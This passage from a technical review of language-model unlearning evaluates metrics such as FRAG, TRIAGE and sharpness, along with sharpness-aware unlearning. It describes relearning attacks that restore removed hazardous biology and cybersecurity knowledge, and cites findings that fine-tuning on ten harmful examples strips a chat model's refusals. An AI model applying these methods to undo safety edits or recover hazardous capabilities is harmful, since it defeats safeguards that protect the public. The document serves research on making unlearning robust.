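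They then trained both models on all the authors for one epoch and measured extraction strength. This score is 1 if a model can produce a whole answer from the question alone, and approaches 0 as it needs more of the answer as a prompt. It rose by 0.01 in the reference model and by 0.14 in the pruned one. So the reference model, which really lacked the knowledge, recovered less even though it was much closer to the original. This may only hold for facts taught by fine-tuning, because a model pretrained without the same facts would probably be much further from the original.

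Barriers were even less informative here. Chen and colleagues measured the barrier on the forget set between the original 1B model and 46 edited versions of it. The barrier was zero for 42 of them, including some that recovered almost everything and some that recovered little. The other four, all edited by selective pruning, had barriers.

### Scoring where an edit falls

As an alternative, Chen and colleagues propose the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which compares the location of an edit with the weights that matter most for each kind of text. Each layer of a language model multiplies a list of input signals by a matrix of weights. Let $W_{ij}$ be the original weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical strength of input $j$ on forget and retain text. The weight's importance for each is

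$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $D$ is the list of squared changes to the weights, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. A high FRAG score means the edit mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and left those that matter for the retain set largely unchanged.

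For example, a model might have two weights of size 1. The first has an input of strength 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has the reverse. Ignoring $\epsilon$, this gives $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. An edit that changes only the first weight by 1 has a distance of 1 and a FRAG score of about 0.94. An edit that changes both weights by 1 has a larger distance, 1.41, but a score of 0. Making either edit ten times larger would multiply its distance by ten and leave its score the same.

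Subtracting the second cosine corrects for random noise, which affects both kinds of weight equally. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first cosine alone was about 0.38 for noise and 0.22 for the researchers' own method, so noise would have ranked higher. After the subtraction, the scores were about 0.004 for noise and 0.092 for the method.

FRAG should predict recovery because, during fine-tuning, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the strength of input $j$. If that input is inactive on retain text, training on retain text cannot change the weight, so an edit to it will persist. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens when the attacker also has forget data, which makes the input active again.

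However, this argument is about whether an edit resists training, and it doesn't establish that the knowledge was erased. An edit to weights that the retain text never uses would survive this kind of training whether it deleted the knowledge or only blocked access to it.

### Testing FRAG against distance

Chen and colleagues compared both measurements with recovery in 30 models that had unlearned fictitious authors, leaving out any that had collapsed. Recovery was the rise in extraction strength after one epoch of training on forget and retain data together. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and would be $-1$ if models with higher scores always recovered less.

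The correlation was $-0.78$ for FRAG and $-0.36$ for distance. Six of the 30 models came from the researchers' own unlearning method, which uses the same importance scores as FRAG and might have made FRAG's correlation look stronger. Without those six, the correlation was still $-0.74$ for FRAG but weakened to $-0.10$ for distance. Among the larger 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation for distance changed sign, to $+0.13$.

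FRAG's advantage appears much smaller in the paper's scores for individual models. Ranking the same 24 models by those scores gives a correlation of about $-0.3$ for FRAG, rather than the published $-0.74$. The same calculation for distance reproduces the published $-0.10$. Rounding in the scores is too slight to explain the difference, so the published figures for FRAG need some caution.

FRAG also has trouble ranking dense edits, which change nearly all the weights a little. Most unlearning by fine-tuning produces dense edits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these edits all get very low scores and that FRAG separates them only coarsely. In one pair of 3-billion-parameter models, the NPO and RMU edits both scored 0.00001. After retraining, extraction strength rose by 0.19 in the NPO model and by 0.68 in the RMU model. FRAG is therefore better at distinguishing pruning from fine-tuning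 than at distinguishing good fine-tuning methods from bad ones.

### Pruning the weights that matter for the forget set

Forget-Retain Pruning turns the same idea into an unlearning method. For each output $i$ of a layer, it gives every incoming weight the score

$$S_{ij} = \operatorname{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\operatorname{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\operatorname{rank}(|W_{ij}|),$$

where a larger value has a higher rank, $\beta$ sets how strongly to protect the retain set, and $\lambda$ favours large weights. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of them.

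This let Chen and colleagues compare models at nearly the same weight distance. One model edited with their method had moved 122.8, and one edited by selective pruning had moved 120.1. Extraction strength rose by 0.049 in the first and 0.144 in the second, a gap that distance cannot explain. The first model had also lost more of its general usefulness, which might have explained some of the gap, but the method also reduced recovery by a factor of 1.9 to 4.9 in a separate comparison with RMU models of similar usefulness.

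On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the method cut accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on retain data did not raise it. But the method also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU kept MMLU accuracy at 78.2%, but it lowered cybersecurity accuracy only to 47.9%, and retraining raised that to 55.2%.

Results from longer training make it doubtful that the pruned knowledge was really gone. The table shows extraction strength while 1-billion-parameter models were trained on forget and retain data.

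| Model | Before retraining | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

The pruned model looks close to the reference after one epoch but is much nearer to NPO after ten. Its excess over the reference by then, 0.387, suggests that it had kept much of what it seemed to have forgotten. FRAG correctly predicted only that the facts would return more slowly.

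### Collapsed models

Chen and colleagues produced one collapsed model by pruning weights by size alone, again removing 3% of them from a model that was supposed to forget 10% of the authors. The weights moved a distance of 236, twice as far as with Forget-Retain Pruning, and extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after retraining on retain data. By that measure, the model had forgotten the authors more thoroughly than the reference model, which scored about 0.06. But its general usefulness had dropped from about 0.6 to zero and hardly recovered, because pruning by size had removed weights that every task needed.

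Gradient ascent produced a collapsed model that looked the same at first, with an extraction strength of 0.033 and a usefulness of zero, but its weights had moved a distance of only 1.3. One epoch of training on the retain authors restored its usefulness to 0.596 and raised its extraction strength to 0.392. The collapse had masked the retained abilities along with the forgotten ones.

Distance did distinguish these two collapsed models, since the one that stayed broken had moved about 180 times as far as the other. This is a reason to treat a very large distance as a warning of lasting damage, but not as a sign of selective erasure.

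Measuring general ability both before and after retraining would separate these cases. Siddiqui and colleagues' resistant classifiers still recognized around 90% of ordinary test photographs, so collapse alone does not explain their finding about distance.

### Changes in the model's sensitivity

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also looks for the location of an edit, but its main score does not measure weight distance. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, it computes the average squared gradient,

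$$G_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

an estimate of a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information. This is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. The score is the relative change in the whole list of values after unlearning:

$$\frac{\lVert G(C;\theta_0) - G(C;\theta_u) \rVert}{\lVert G(C;\theta_0) \rVert}.$$

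The score measures how much an edit changed the model's sensitivity to its weights on a particular kind of text. The researchers calculate it on the forget set, on related text that the model should retain, and on general text from Wikipedia.

A large change on related text did not reliably mean that the model had lost related knowledge. When Llama 3.1 8B unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity with DPO, the score was 17.8% on related text and 7.6% on the forget set, but accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Across 12 unlearning methods, the gap between the two scores was essentially uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy.

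The researchers tested relearning by training the models for five epochs on 50 documents from the forget set. Models whose sensitivity had changed more on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 across 11 models. The Pearson correlation was 0.76 with three collapsed models excluded.

The amount each model had forgotten explains most of this apparent conflict with the idea that a bigger change makes a deeper edit. The accuracy figures in the table are averages of the biology and cybersecurity test results.

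| Unlearning method | Score on forget set | Score on general text | Accuracy lost in unlearning | Accuracy regained in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods with almost no effect | 0.03% to 0.08% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.3 to 0.4 points | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU | 7.1% | 0.2% | 27.6 points | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.4% | 0.5% | 30.8 points | 30.2 points |
| NPO | 6.1% | 1.9% | 16.8 points | 15.9 points |
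| SimNPO | 6.6% | 2.2% | 18.3 points | 17.3 points |
| DPO | 7.6% | 0.2% | 5.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Gradient ascent (collapsed) | 4.2% | 15.3% | 31.4 points | 0.0 points |

*Adaptive RMU and SimNPO are variants of RMU and NPO.*

The models produced by the three methods in the first row had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to regain. The next five regained at least about 95% of what they had lost. By that standard they were equally shallow, and they regained different numbers of points because they had lost different numbers. Among these five, DPO had the highest score on the forget set and the smallest recovery, which is the opposite of the overall trend. The correlation comes mainly from the difference between models that had changed and models that had not.

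The score on general text is more useful because it was high for the collapsed models and low for the rest. An evaluator could treat a high score as a warning that a lack of recovery might not mean much, although an ordinary test of general knowledge would work just as well. On MMLU, for example, the gradient ascent model scored 27%, barely above guessing, while the original scored 66%.

Any diagnostic can run into the same difficulty if researchers judge it by how many points a model regains. Dividing the points regained by the points lost would be fairer, provided the model had forgotten enough for the ratio to be stable. The ratio would then be close to 1 for each of the five shallow edits, so a diagnostic that ranked one as much deeper than another would be wrong.

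## Sharpness around an unlearned model

Measuring sharpness requires only the edited model, while weight distance and loss barriers also require a second model, usually the original. An outsider could therefore measure sharpness even if the developer never released the original weights. The evaluator shifts the weights slightly and checks how much a chosen loss changes. If a tiny shift brings the unlearned material back, the edit probably hid that material rather than removing it.

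### Ways to measure sharpness

Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss on a chosen dataset. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$S_{\max} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta).$$

Nobody can search every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so researchers usually take one step of length $\rho$ along the gradient and measure the loss there. Several smaller steps give a better estimate. Either estimate may be too low, because the loss may be higher in a direction they didn't try.

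Average sharpness uses random movements instead:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\delta)\big] - L(\theta).$$

An evaluator estimates sharpness by adding random noise to all the weights, measuring the loss, and averaging the results over several draws of noise.

Other measures come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace is the total curvature over all directions. When the noise is small, average sharpness is about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (Ballas and Diou, 2026) calculates how much noise in the weights raises a model's expected loss, and the curvature term in that calculation is the same expression.

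The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. But multiplying it by a single vector $v$ takes only two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\mu v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\mu}$$

for a small number $\mu$. Repeating this multiplication, and rescaling the result to length 1 each time, turns a random vector towards the direction of strongest curvature. For the trace, the evaluator fills $v$ with random values of $+1$ and $-1$ and computes $v^{\top}Hv$. The average over many such vectors equals the trace, because the products of different entries cancel out.

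### Looking for a drop in the loss

These measures were designed for ordinary training, where the model sits near a minimum and a movement of the weights could raise its loss. After unlearning, the danger is the reverse. The model's prediction loss on the forget set is already high, and the edit is fragile if a small movement can lower it. The relevant quantity is the largest possible drop,

$$L_f(\theta_u) - \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho} L_f(\theta_u+\delta) \;\approx\; \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta_u)\rVert_2,$$

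where $L_f$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set. If the unlearning objective is this loss with its sign flipped, the drop is the same thing as the worst-case sharpness of the objective. For the masked version of the original toy model, the approximation predicts a drop of 0.1 at a radius of 0.1, close to the true drop of 0.095.

Average sharpness can miss this kind of fragility. Random noise moves the weights uphill as often as downhill, so the effect of the slope cancels and only the curvature remains. A model on a steep but straight slope would have an average sharpness of zero, even though a short step downhill could restore the unlearned knowledge. A random direction is also almost perpendicular to the gradient, with a cosine typically around 0.00001 in a model with 7 billion weights.

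Without a reference model, a gentle slope is as hard to interpret as slow relearning. If an edited model's slope is much gentler than the reference model's, something besides a lack of the knowledge is probably hindering learning.

### Deriving sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan and colleagues train a model to withstand an attacker who can move its weights by up to $\rho$ in whichever direction undoes the most forgetting:

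$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the unlearning objective, which is low when unlearning succeeds, so the attacker tries to raise it. The term in brackets is the loss that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses, originally to help models generalize to new data.

For a small radius, a straight-line approximation is enough to solve the attacker's problem:

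$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^{\top}\nabla\ell_f(\theta).$$

The last term is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses the full length allowed, so the worst movement is

$$\delta^{*} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2}.$$

Putting this back into the approximation gives

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^{*}) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

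SAM therefore adds a penalty for steepness. Curvature enters when training tries to reduce that penalty. If $v$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, the derivative of the gradient's length is $Hv$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of $\ell_f$. The forget part of each update then follows

$$\nabla\ell_f(\theta) + \rho Hv \approx \nabla\ell_f(\theta+\rho v),$$

which is simply the gradient at the attacked weights. This means that the algorithm never has to compute the Hessian:

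1. Compute the gradient of the unlearning objective at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ along it.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position.
4. Return to the starting weights and update them with this second gradient, plus $\lambda$ times the ordinary retain gradient.

The algebra doesn't quite establish Fan and colleagues' conclusion that training drives $Hv$ towards zero and so flattens the landscape. Training settles where $\nabla\ell_f + \rho Hv + \lambda\nabla\ell_r = 0$, and these terms can cancel without any of them being zero. Showing that the landscape became flatter still requires measuring its sharpness.

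They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss landscape. Randomized smoothing averages the objective over random noise in the weights. A gradient penalty adds $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert_2$ directly to the objective, and curvature regularization penalizes the change in the gradient over a short step. Weight averaging averages checkpoints from a single unlearning run, whereas Cheng and Amiri averaged separately unlearned models.

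### Relearning in language models

In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B. They then retrained the model on 20, 40 or 60 passages from the forget set and averaged the results over five random selections. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25% on WMDP-Bio.

| Unlearning method | MMLU before relearning | WMDP-Bio before relearning | 20 passages, 1 epoch | 60 passages, 1 epoch | 20 passages, 3 epochs |
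|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

All five additions reduced recovery in every setting, and SAM usually helped most. SAM still protected well when the attacker went over the same 20 passages repeatedly, but the protection weakened when the attacker had more passages. SAM's advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 passages to 11 with 40 and 8 with 60.

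After 60 passages, the SAM model had regained 29 points. It can hardly have learned that much biology from so few passages, so most of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. SAM seems to have suppressed the knowledge more strongly without removing it. This fits the earlier result from *Unlearning That Lasts*, where an NPO model trained with SAM recovered strongly without seeing any of the forget set.

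SAM's benefit also depended on the unlearning method. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. After 60 passages, the model unlearned with GradDiff scored 64% on the biology test without SAM and 56% with it. For RMU, the figures were 64% and 60%. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU gains less because it changes only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while relearning can change all of them. When they applied SAM's perturbation to layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7, resistance to relearning improved.

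They repeated the NPO comparison on MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. Two scores measure how closely the model can reproduce the text and how well it answers questions about the content.

| Text and score | Original model | NPO before relearning | NPO after relearning | NPO with SAM before relearning | NPO with SAM after relearning |
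|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, reproduction | 99.6 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 58.4 |
| Books, questions | 58.3 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| News, reproduction | 58.3 | 0.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| News, questions | 62.9 | 43.9 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 54.7 |

SAM reduced every score after relearning, but by only 3 to 9 points. A score of 0.0 before relearning is very little evidence of depth here, because after the attacker retrained them, both NPO models could reproduce more than half as much of the books as the original model could.

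The results also depend on the radius, which was $\rho = 0.01$ in these experiments. On the books data, a radius of 0.001 gave a reproduction score of 70.9 after relearning, slightly worse than using no SAM. A radius of 0.1 lowered the score to 53.0, but the model's score on retained knowledge fell to 23.9, compared with 35.5 at a radius of 0.01 and 67.0 in the original model. Some of the extra resistance at the largest radius may therefore come from general damage to the model.

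SAM also helped against adversarial prompts designed to extract the knowledge without changing any weights. The plain NPO model lost much of its forgetting under these prompts, while the versions with SAM or randomized smoothing lost none. Fan and colleagues found that plain NPO had barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, which makes the edit shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. The smoother versions corrected this, but the SAM model still recovered forgotten knowledge after relearning.

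Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction loss on the forget set along two random directions to check whether the landscape had changed shape. The surface around the NPO model was sharp, and all five additions made it visibly smoother. The plots for the retain set hardly differed. This supports their view that smoothness on the forget set is what matters. But they give no numerical measure of sharpness, and two random directions are unlikely to include the direction in which relearning moves the weights.

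### Small effects in image classifiers

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, give reasons to doubt that SAM makes forgetting deeper. They analyse a simplified two-layer network trained on images that contain a useful signal surrounded by noise. In ordinary training, SAM discourages the network from memorizing the noise. They prove that when the network must also unlearn a forget set by gradient ascent, SAM still does this on the retain set, but on the forget set it fits noise about as much as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does. The advantage they prove for SAM comes from learning the retained data more efficiently.

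Their experiments with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 mostly agree. They used NegGrad, which follows the same principle as GradDiff, to unlearn 3,000 images that the network had strongly memorized. With SGD, accuracy fell to 12.9% on those images and 68.2% on test images. With SAM, the figures were 19.0% and 72.8%, so the network kept more general ability but forgot less.

For the relearning test, Tang and Khanna trained the unlearned networks on the whole forget set for one epoch. They used adaptive SAM (ASAM), a variant that lets larger weights move further. The table shows how many percentage points of forget accuracy the networks regained, averaged over forget sets with high, medium and low memorization.

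| Unlearning method | Relearning rate 0.002 | Relearning rate 0.003 | Relearning rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 8.64 | 11.17 | 12.79 |
| NegGrad with ASAM | 8.53 | 11.03 | 13.02 |
| Random relabeling | 7.12 | 8.50 | 9.62 |
| Random relabeling with ASAM | 6.22 | 7.44 | 8.37 |
| Sharp MinMax with SGD | 13.10 | 15.59 | 16.14 |
| Sharp MinMax with ASAM | 8.33 | 10.67 | 12.71 |

Training with ASAM made only a tiny difference for NegGrad, and did slightly worse at the highest learning rate, although the paper describes the ASAM networks as consistently more resilient. Random relabeling improved by about one point with ASAM. After NegGrad, the network still recognized 97.8% of the least memorized photographs, so accuracy on that forget set could rise by only about two points, which left little room for a difference. Because the attacker trained on every forgotten photograph, the test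 cannot separate recovered memories from new learning.

Sharp MinMax, the paper's own method, selects the weights that matter most for the forget set (30% of the network in these experiments) and makes the forget-set landscape sharper along them. It trains the remaining weights on the retain set with SAM. At the lowest relearning rate, the model unlearned this way regained 8.33 points, about the same as the one unlearned using NegGrad with ASAM. This suggests that resistance to relearning doesn't require a flat forget-set landscape, because if it did, sharpening that landscape should have made recovery easier.

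Flatness before the edit did not help either. When Tang and Khanna unlearned from original networks they had trained with ASAM, those networks regained more accuracy than the ordinary ones in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

### Hallucinated objects in multimodal models

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren et al., 2026) applies SAM to models that describe images. It aims to remove object hallucination, where a model mentions something that isn't in the picture. Its method, SARE, finds the small change to the weights that would bring hallucinations back most strongly and trains the model not to hallucinate even after that change. The paper compares SARE with EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that uses the same data without SAM.

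The table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. The attacker either retrained the model on 140 examples of hallucinations or fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its original training examples.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After 140 hallucination examples | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
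| LLaVA 1.5 7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl 7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl 7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

SAM's clearest success in these studies was on LLaVA. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE roughly halved the rebound but did not prevent it. Erasure is harder to define for hallucination, because hallucination is a tendency to make a certain kind of error and there may be no stored fact to delete.

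Fang and colleagues attribute EFUF's failure to its leaving the model in a sharp minimum, but they did not measure sharpness. They judged that an exact calculation would take too much computation for models of this size, and used the rebound under further training as a proxy. This makes their explanation circular, because the return of hallucinations is both their evidence for sharpness and what sharpness is supposed to explain. A rough estimate would have been feasible, since a single step along the gradient takes little more computation than one step of training.

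### Does measured flatness reveal erasure?

The experiments so far support the claim that training for flatness often makes an edit harder to reverse. The improvement is large in some language and multimodal models and very small in the image classifiers. A much stronger claim would be that an evaluator can measure the flatness around any edited model and tell whether the edit masked a capability or erased it. Training with SAM could make edits harder to reverse even if sharpness could not be used to distinguish masking from erasure.

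Testing the stronger claim would require models edited with several unlearning methods, including some that don't optimize for flatness, and preferably a reference model. Researchers would exclude collapsed models, measure the sharpness of the rest on the forget set before any relearning, and then check whether sharpness predicted how much more each model recovered than the reference did.

None of the studies described here does this. Fan and colleagues compare several methods but show flatness only in plots. Tang and Khanna quantify flatness as the share of a plotted region where the loss stays low, but they don't relate it to recovery. The networks they unlearned with SAM generally had flatter landscapes, except on the most memorized photographs, where NegGrad with SGD had the flatter one. *SAUL* (2026) compares ways to train a resistant model, using the method of Fan and colleagues as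 a baseline to test whether forget-side sharpness is enough or whether it also helps to set an explicit forgetting target and apply SAM to the retain set.

Two other papers come close to the right kind of test but use different measurements. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) calculates a score called J-Access before relearning to indicate how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains. Across unlearned models, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with later recovery, and the correlation was positive within each of eight unlearning methods. This is modest but useful evidence that a measurement taken beforehand can predict recovery, although J-Access did not identify which facts would return. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) examines whether deleted images reappear in image generators when similar images remain easy for the model to reconstruct.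 It studies small changes to the images rather than to the weights, so it does not measure sharpness.

The sensitivity score in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measures how much the squared gradients changed during unlearning, not how steep the landscape is afterwards, so it does not fill the gap.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling can change sharpness without changing any outputs. The reversed rankings in the toy model showed that this objection applies here too.

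Ballas and Diou demonstrated the problem in a trained two-layer network. They multiplied the first layer's weights and biases by a factor between 0.1 and 10, then divided the second layer's weights by the same factor. The network still computed the same function, but its sharpness at a fixed radius changed considerably.

One reply is to compare only edits to the same copy of a model. Another is that ordinary relearning also depends on scale, so the masked toy model's low sharpness after rescaling correctly predicted its resistance to relearning. It would be a mistake to interpret that resistance as erasure.

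A scale-invariant measure is the more direct answer. ASAM's version of sharpness limits each weight's movement in proportion to its size:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta/|\theta|\rVert_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta),$$

where the division is separate for each weight. Multiplying a weight by 10 also allows it to move 10 times as far, so the effect of the rescaling should cancel exactly. In Ballas and Diou's experiment, the ASAM estimate nevertheless drifted, probably because of how they approximated the worst movement. Their own measure scales the movement by the size of each whole layer, and it stayed roughly constant.

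Even a perfectly invariant measure can fail to detect masking. In the toy model, proportional movements change the gate to $g(1+\epsilon_0)$ and each strength to $a_i(1+\epsilon_i)$, so the output becomes

$$g a_i\,(1+\epsilon_0)(1+\epsilon_i).$$

The result depends only on the original output $g a_i$. The masked and erased models both output 0 for every fact, so they have the same adaptive sharpness at every scale. It is zero, because a weight of 0 cannot move under this rule. The adaptive measure therefore can't distinguish the two edits, which is the only reason it doesn't rank them in the wrong order. Allowing weights of 0 to move by a small fixed amount would make the measure depend on scale again.

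### Moving beyond the tested radius

Sharpness describes a small neighbourhood, and relearning may leave it almost immediately. Suppose that an attacker fine-tunes all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by about that amount, which gives a total distance of

$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{7\times10^{9}} \approx 0.8.$$

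This is about 80 times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used in training. The landscape could be flat within the tested radius and drop steeply just outside it.

The calculation compares the lengths of the movements but ignores their directions. SAM moves the weights along the steepest slope, while much of Adam's first step may have little effect on the forgotten knowledge. SAM also provided some protection in experiments where relearning almost certainly moved the weights beyond the radius, so training against small movements can help against larger ones. But that protection weakened as the attacker used more passages.

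An evaluator could measure the largest drop in loss at several radii, up to the distance that relearning usually covers. One step along the gradient would be a poor approximation at the larger radii, so the evaluator would have to search for the lowest loss over many steps. That search is a relearning attack, so the sharpness measurement would lose its main advantage, which is that it takes less compute.

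### Flatness does not identify the features a model uses

Two models can have equally flat loss landscapes and still rely on different information. Ballas and Diou give a two-feature example in which every quantity can be calculated. Their example concerns generalization across different kinds of data, but the same limitation applies to unlearning.

A linear model has to predict a label of $+1$ or $-1$. One feature is noisy but has the same relation to the label everywhere. The other is a shortcut that predicts the label almost perfectly in each of two settings, but with opposite signs. For the first setting, the Hessian of the squared-error loss is

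$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 2 & 4.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best model for that setting gives the reliable feature a weight of about 0.0003 and the shortcut a weight of about 0.499. Its loss is about 0.001 in that setting but about 2.0 in the other, where the shortcut points the wrong way. The best model for both settings together gives them weights of 0.1 and 0, respectively, and has a loss of 0.45 in each setting.

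Because the loss is quadratic, the Hessian doesn't depend on the model's weights. Both models therefore have the same curvature in the first setting, although one relies almost entirely on the shortcut and the other ignores it. Neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue differs between them. Sharpness was also worse than barriers at identifying strategies in the text classifiers that Juneja and colleagues studied.

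A defender of sharpness could measure it on several altered datasets, much as Lubana and colleagues changed one attribute of an image at a time. For an unlearned language model, one dataset might present the facts as direct questions, another might present the same facts as sentences to complete, and a third might present them in translation. A model whose loss was flat on the direct questions but steep on the translations would probably have learned to suppress only one form of the answer.

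## Safety basins and the few directions that break them

When an edit has no forget set, as is often the case with safety fine-tuning, researchers can count refusals as they shift the model's weights in random directions. The region in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests is its safety basin. Several popular models have wide basins, but training on ten harmful examples can make such a model comply with most harmful requests. Random shifts almost never move the weights in the directions that training does, so a wide basin is not enough to show that an edit is deep.

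### Shifting a chat model at random

Peng and colleagues studied four chat models that refuse harmful requests. For each model they drew a random number for every weight, which gives a random direction $d$, and rescaled it separately in each layer $i$:

$$\hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert.$$

Moving the model to $\theta + \alpha\hat{d}$ shifts each layer by a fraction $\alpha$ of its own length. Doubling a layer's weights would double its shift too, so this method is less vulnerable to rescaling than ordinary sharpness.

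They took 20 steps along each direction and recorded the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. The requests were the first 80 in AdvBench, a standard collection, and a response counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase.

The attack success rate stayed as low as in the unshifted model close to the original weights, then rose almost in a single step further out. All four models showed this pattern, and larger models had wider basins. Accuracy on questions about mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

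A keyword search can count nonsense as compliance, since nonsense contains no refusal phrases. Peng and colleagues report that the shifted models still produced fluent text where the attack success rate was high. They stopped at $\alpha = 0.5$ because the models were completely broken beyond that.

The basin's flat floor and abrupt edge may come partly from how answers are scored. For example, a model might begin its answer with a refusal with probability 0.99 and with "Sure" otherwise. If it always picks the likelier option, noise that lowers the probability of refusal to 0.55 doesn't change its choice, but slightly more noise does. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins when they marked whole answers right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they used the model's probabilities. They argue that the cutoff between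 answers is not the full explanation, because inside the basin a model often reworded its answer and still got it right. Even so, refusals can become steadily less likely while the measured floor stays flat.

Peng and colleagues first noticed a flat region on the straight path from the Llama 2 7B base model to its chat version. The chat model's neighbours on the path were just as safe, although the researchers had thought it might sit at a sharp point because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. As expected, the base model refused far less. When they used the chat format, the keyword search counted some of its responses as refusals, but only because it had repeated the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

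### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate after a shift of $\alpha$, then

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big], \qquad S(\alpha) < 100.$$

They average the result over three random directions, having found that using eight made little difference.

The condition on the right leaves out every point where the model refuses nothing. If two models refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside, and one basin is twice as wide as the other, the formula taken literally gives both a score of 100. Counting the omitted points as zeros would give the wider basin twice the score of the narrower one. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

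The score also depends on the prompt. Removing the system prompt from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 lowered its VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8. The weights did not change, so the drop cannot reflect a difference in the knowledge they hold.

Peng and colleagues propose that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning. They tested this by training two models on harmful examples for five epochs. The table gives attack success rates in percent on all 520 AdvBench requests.

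| Model | VISAGE | Before training | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
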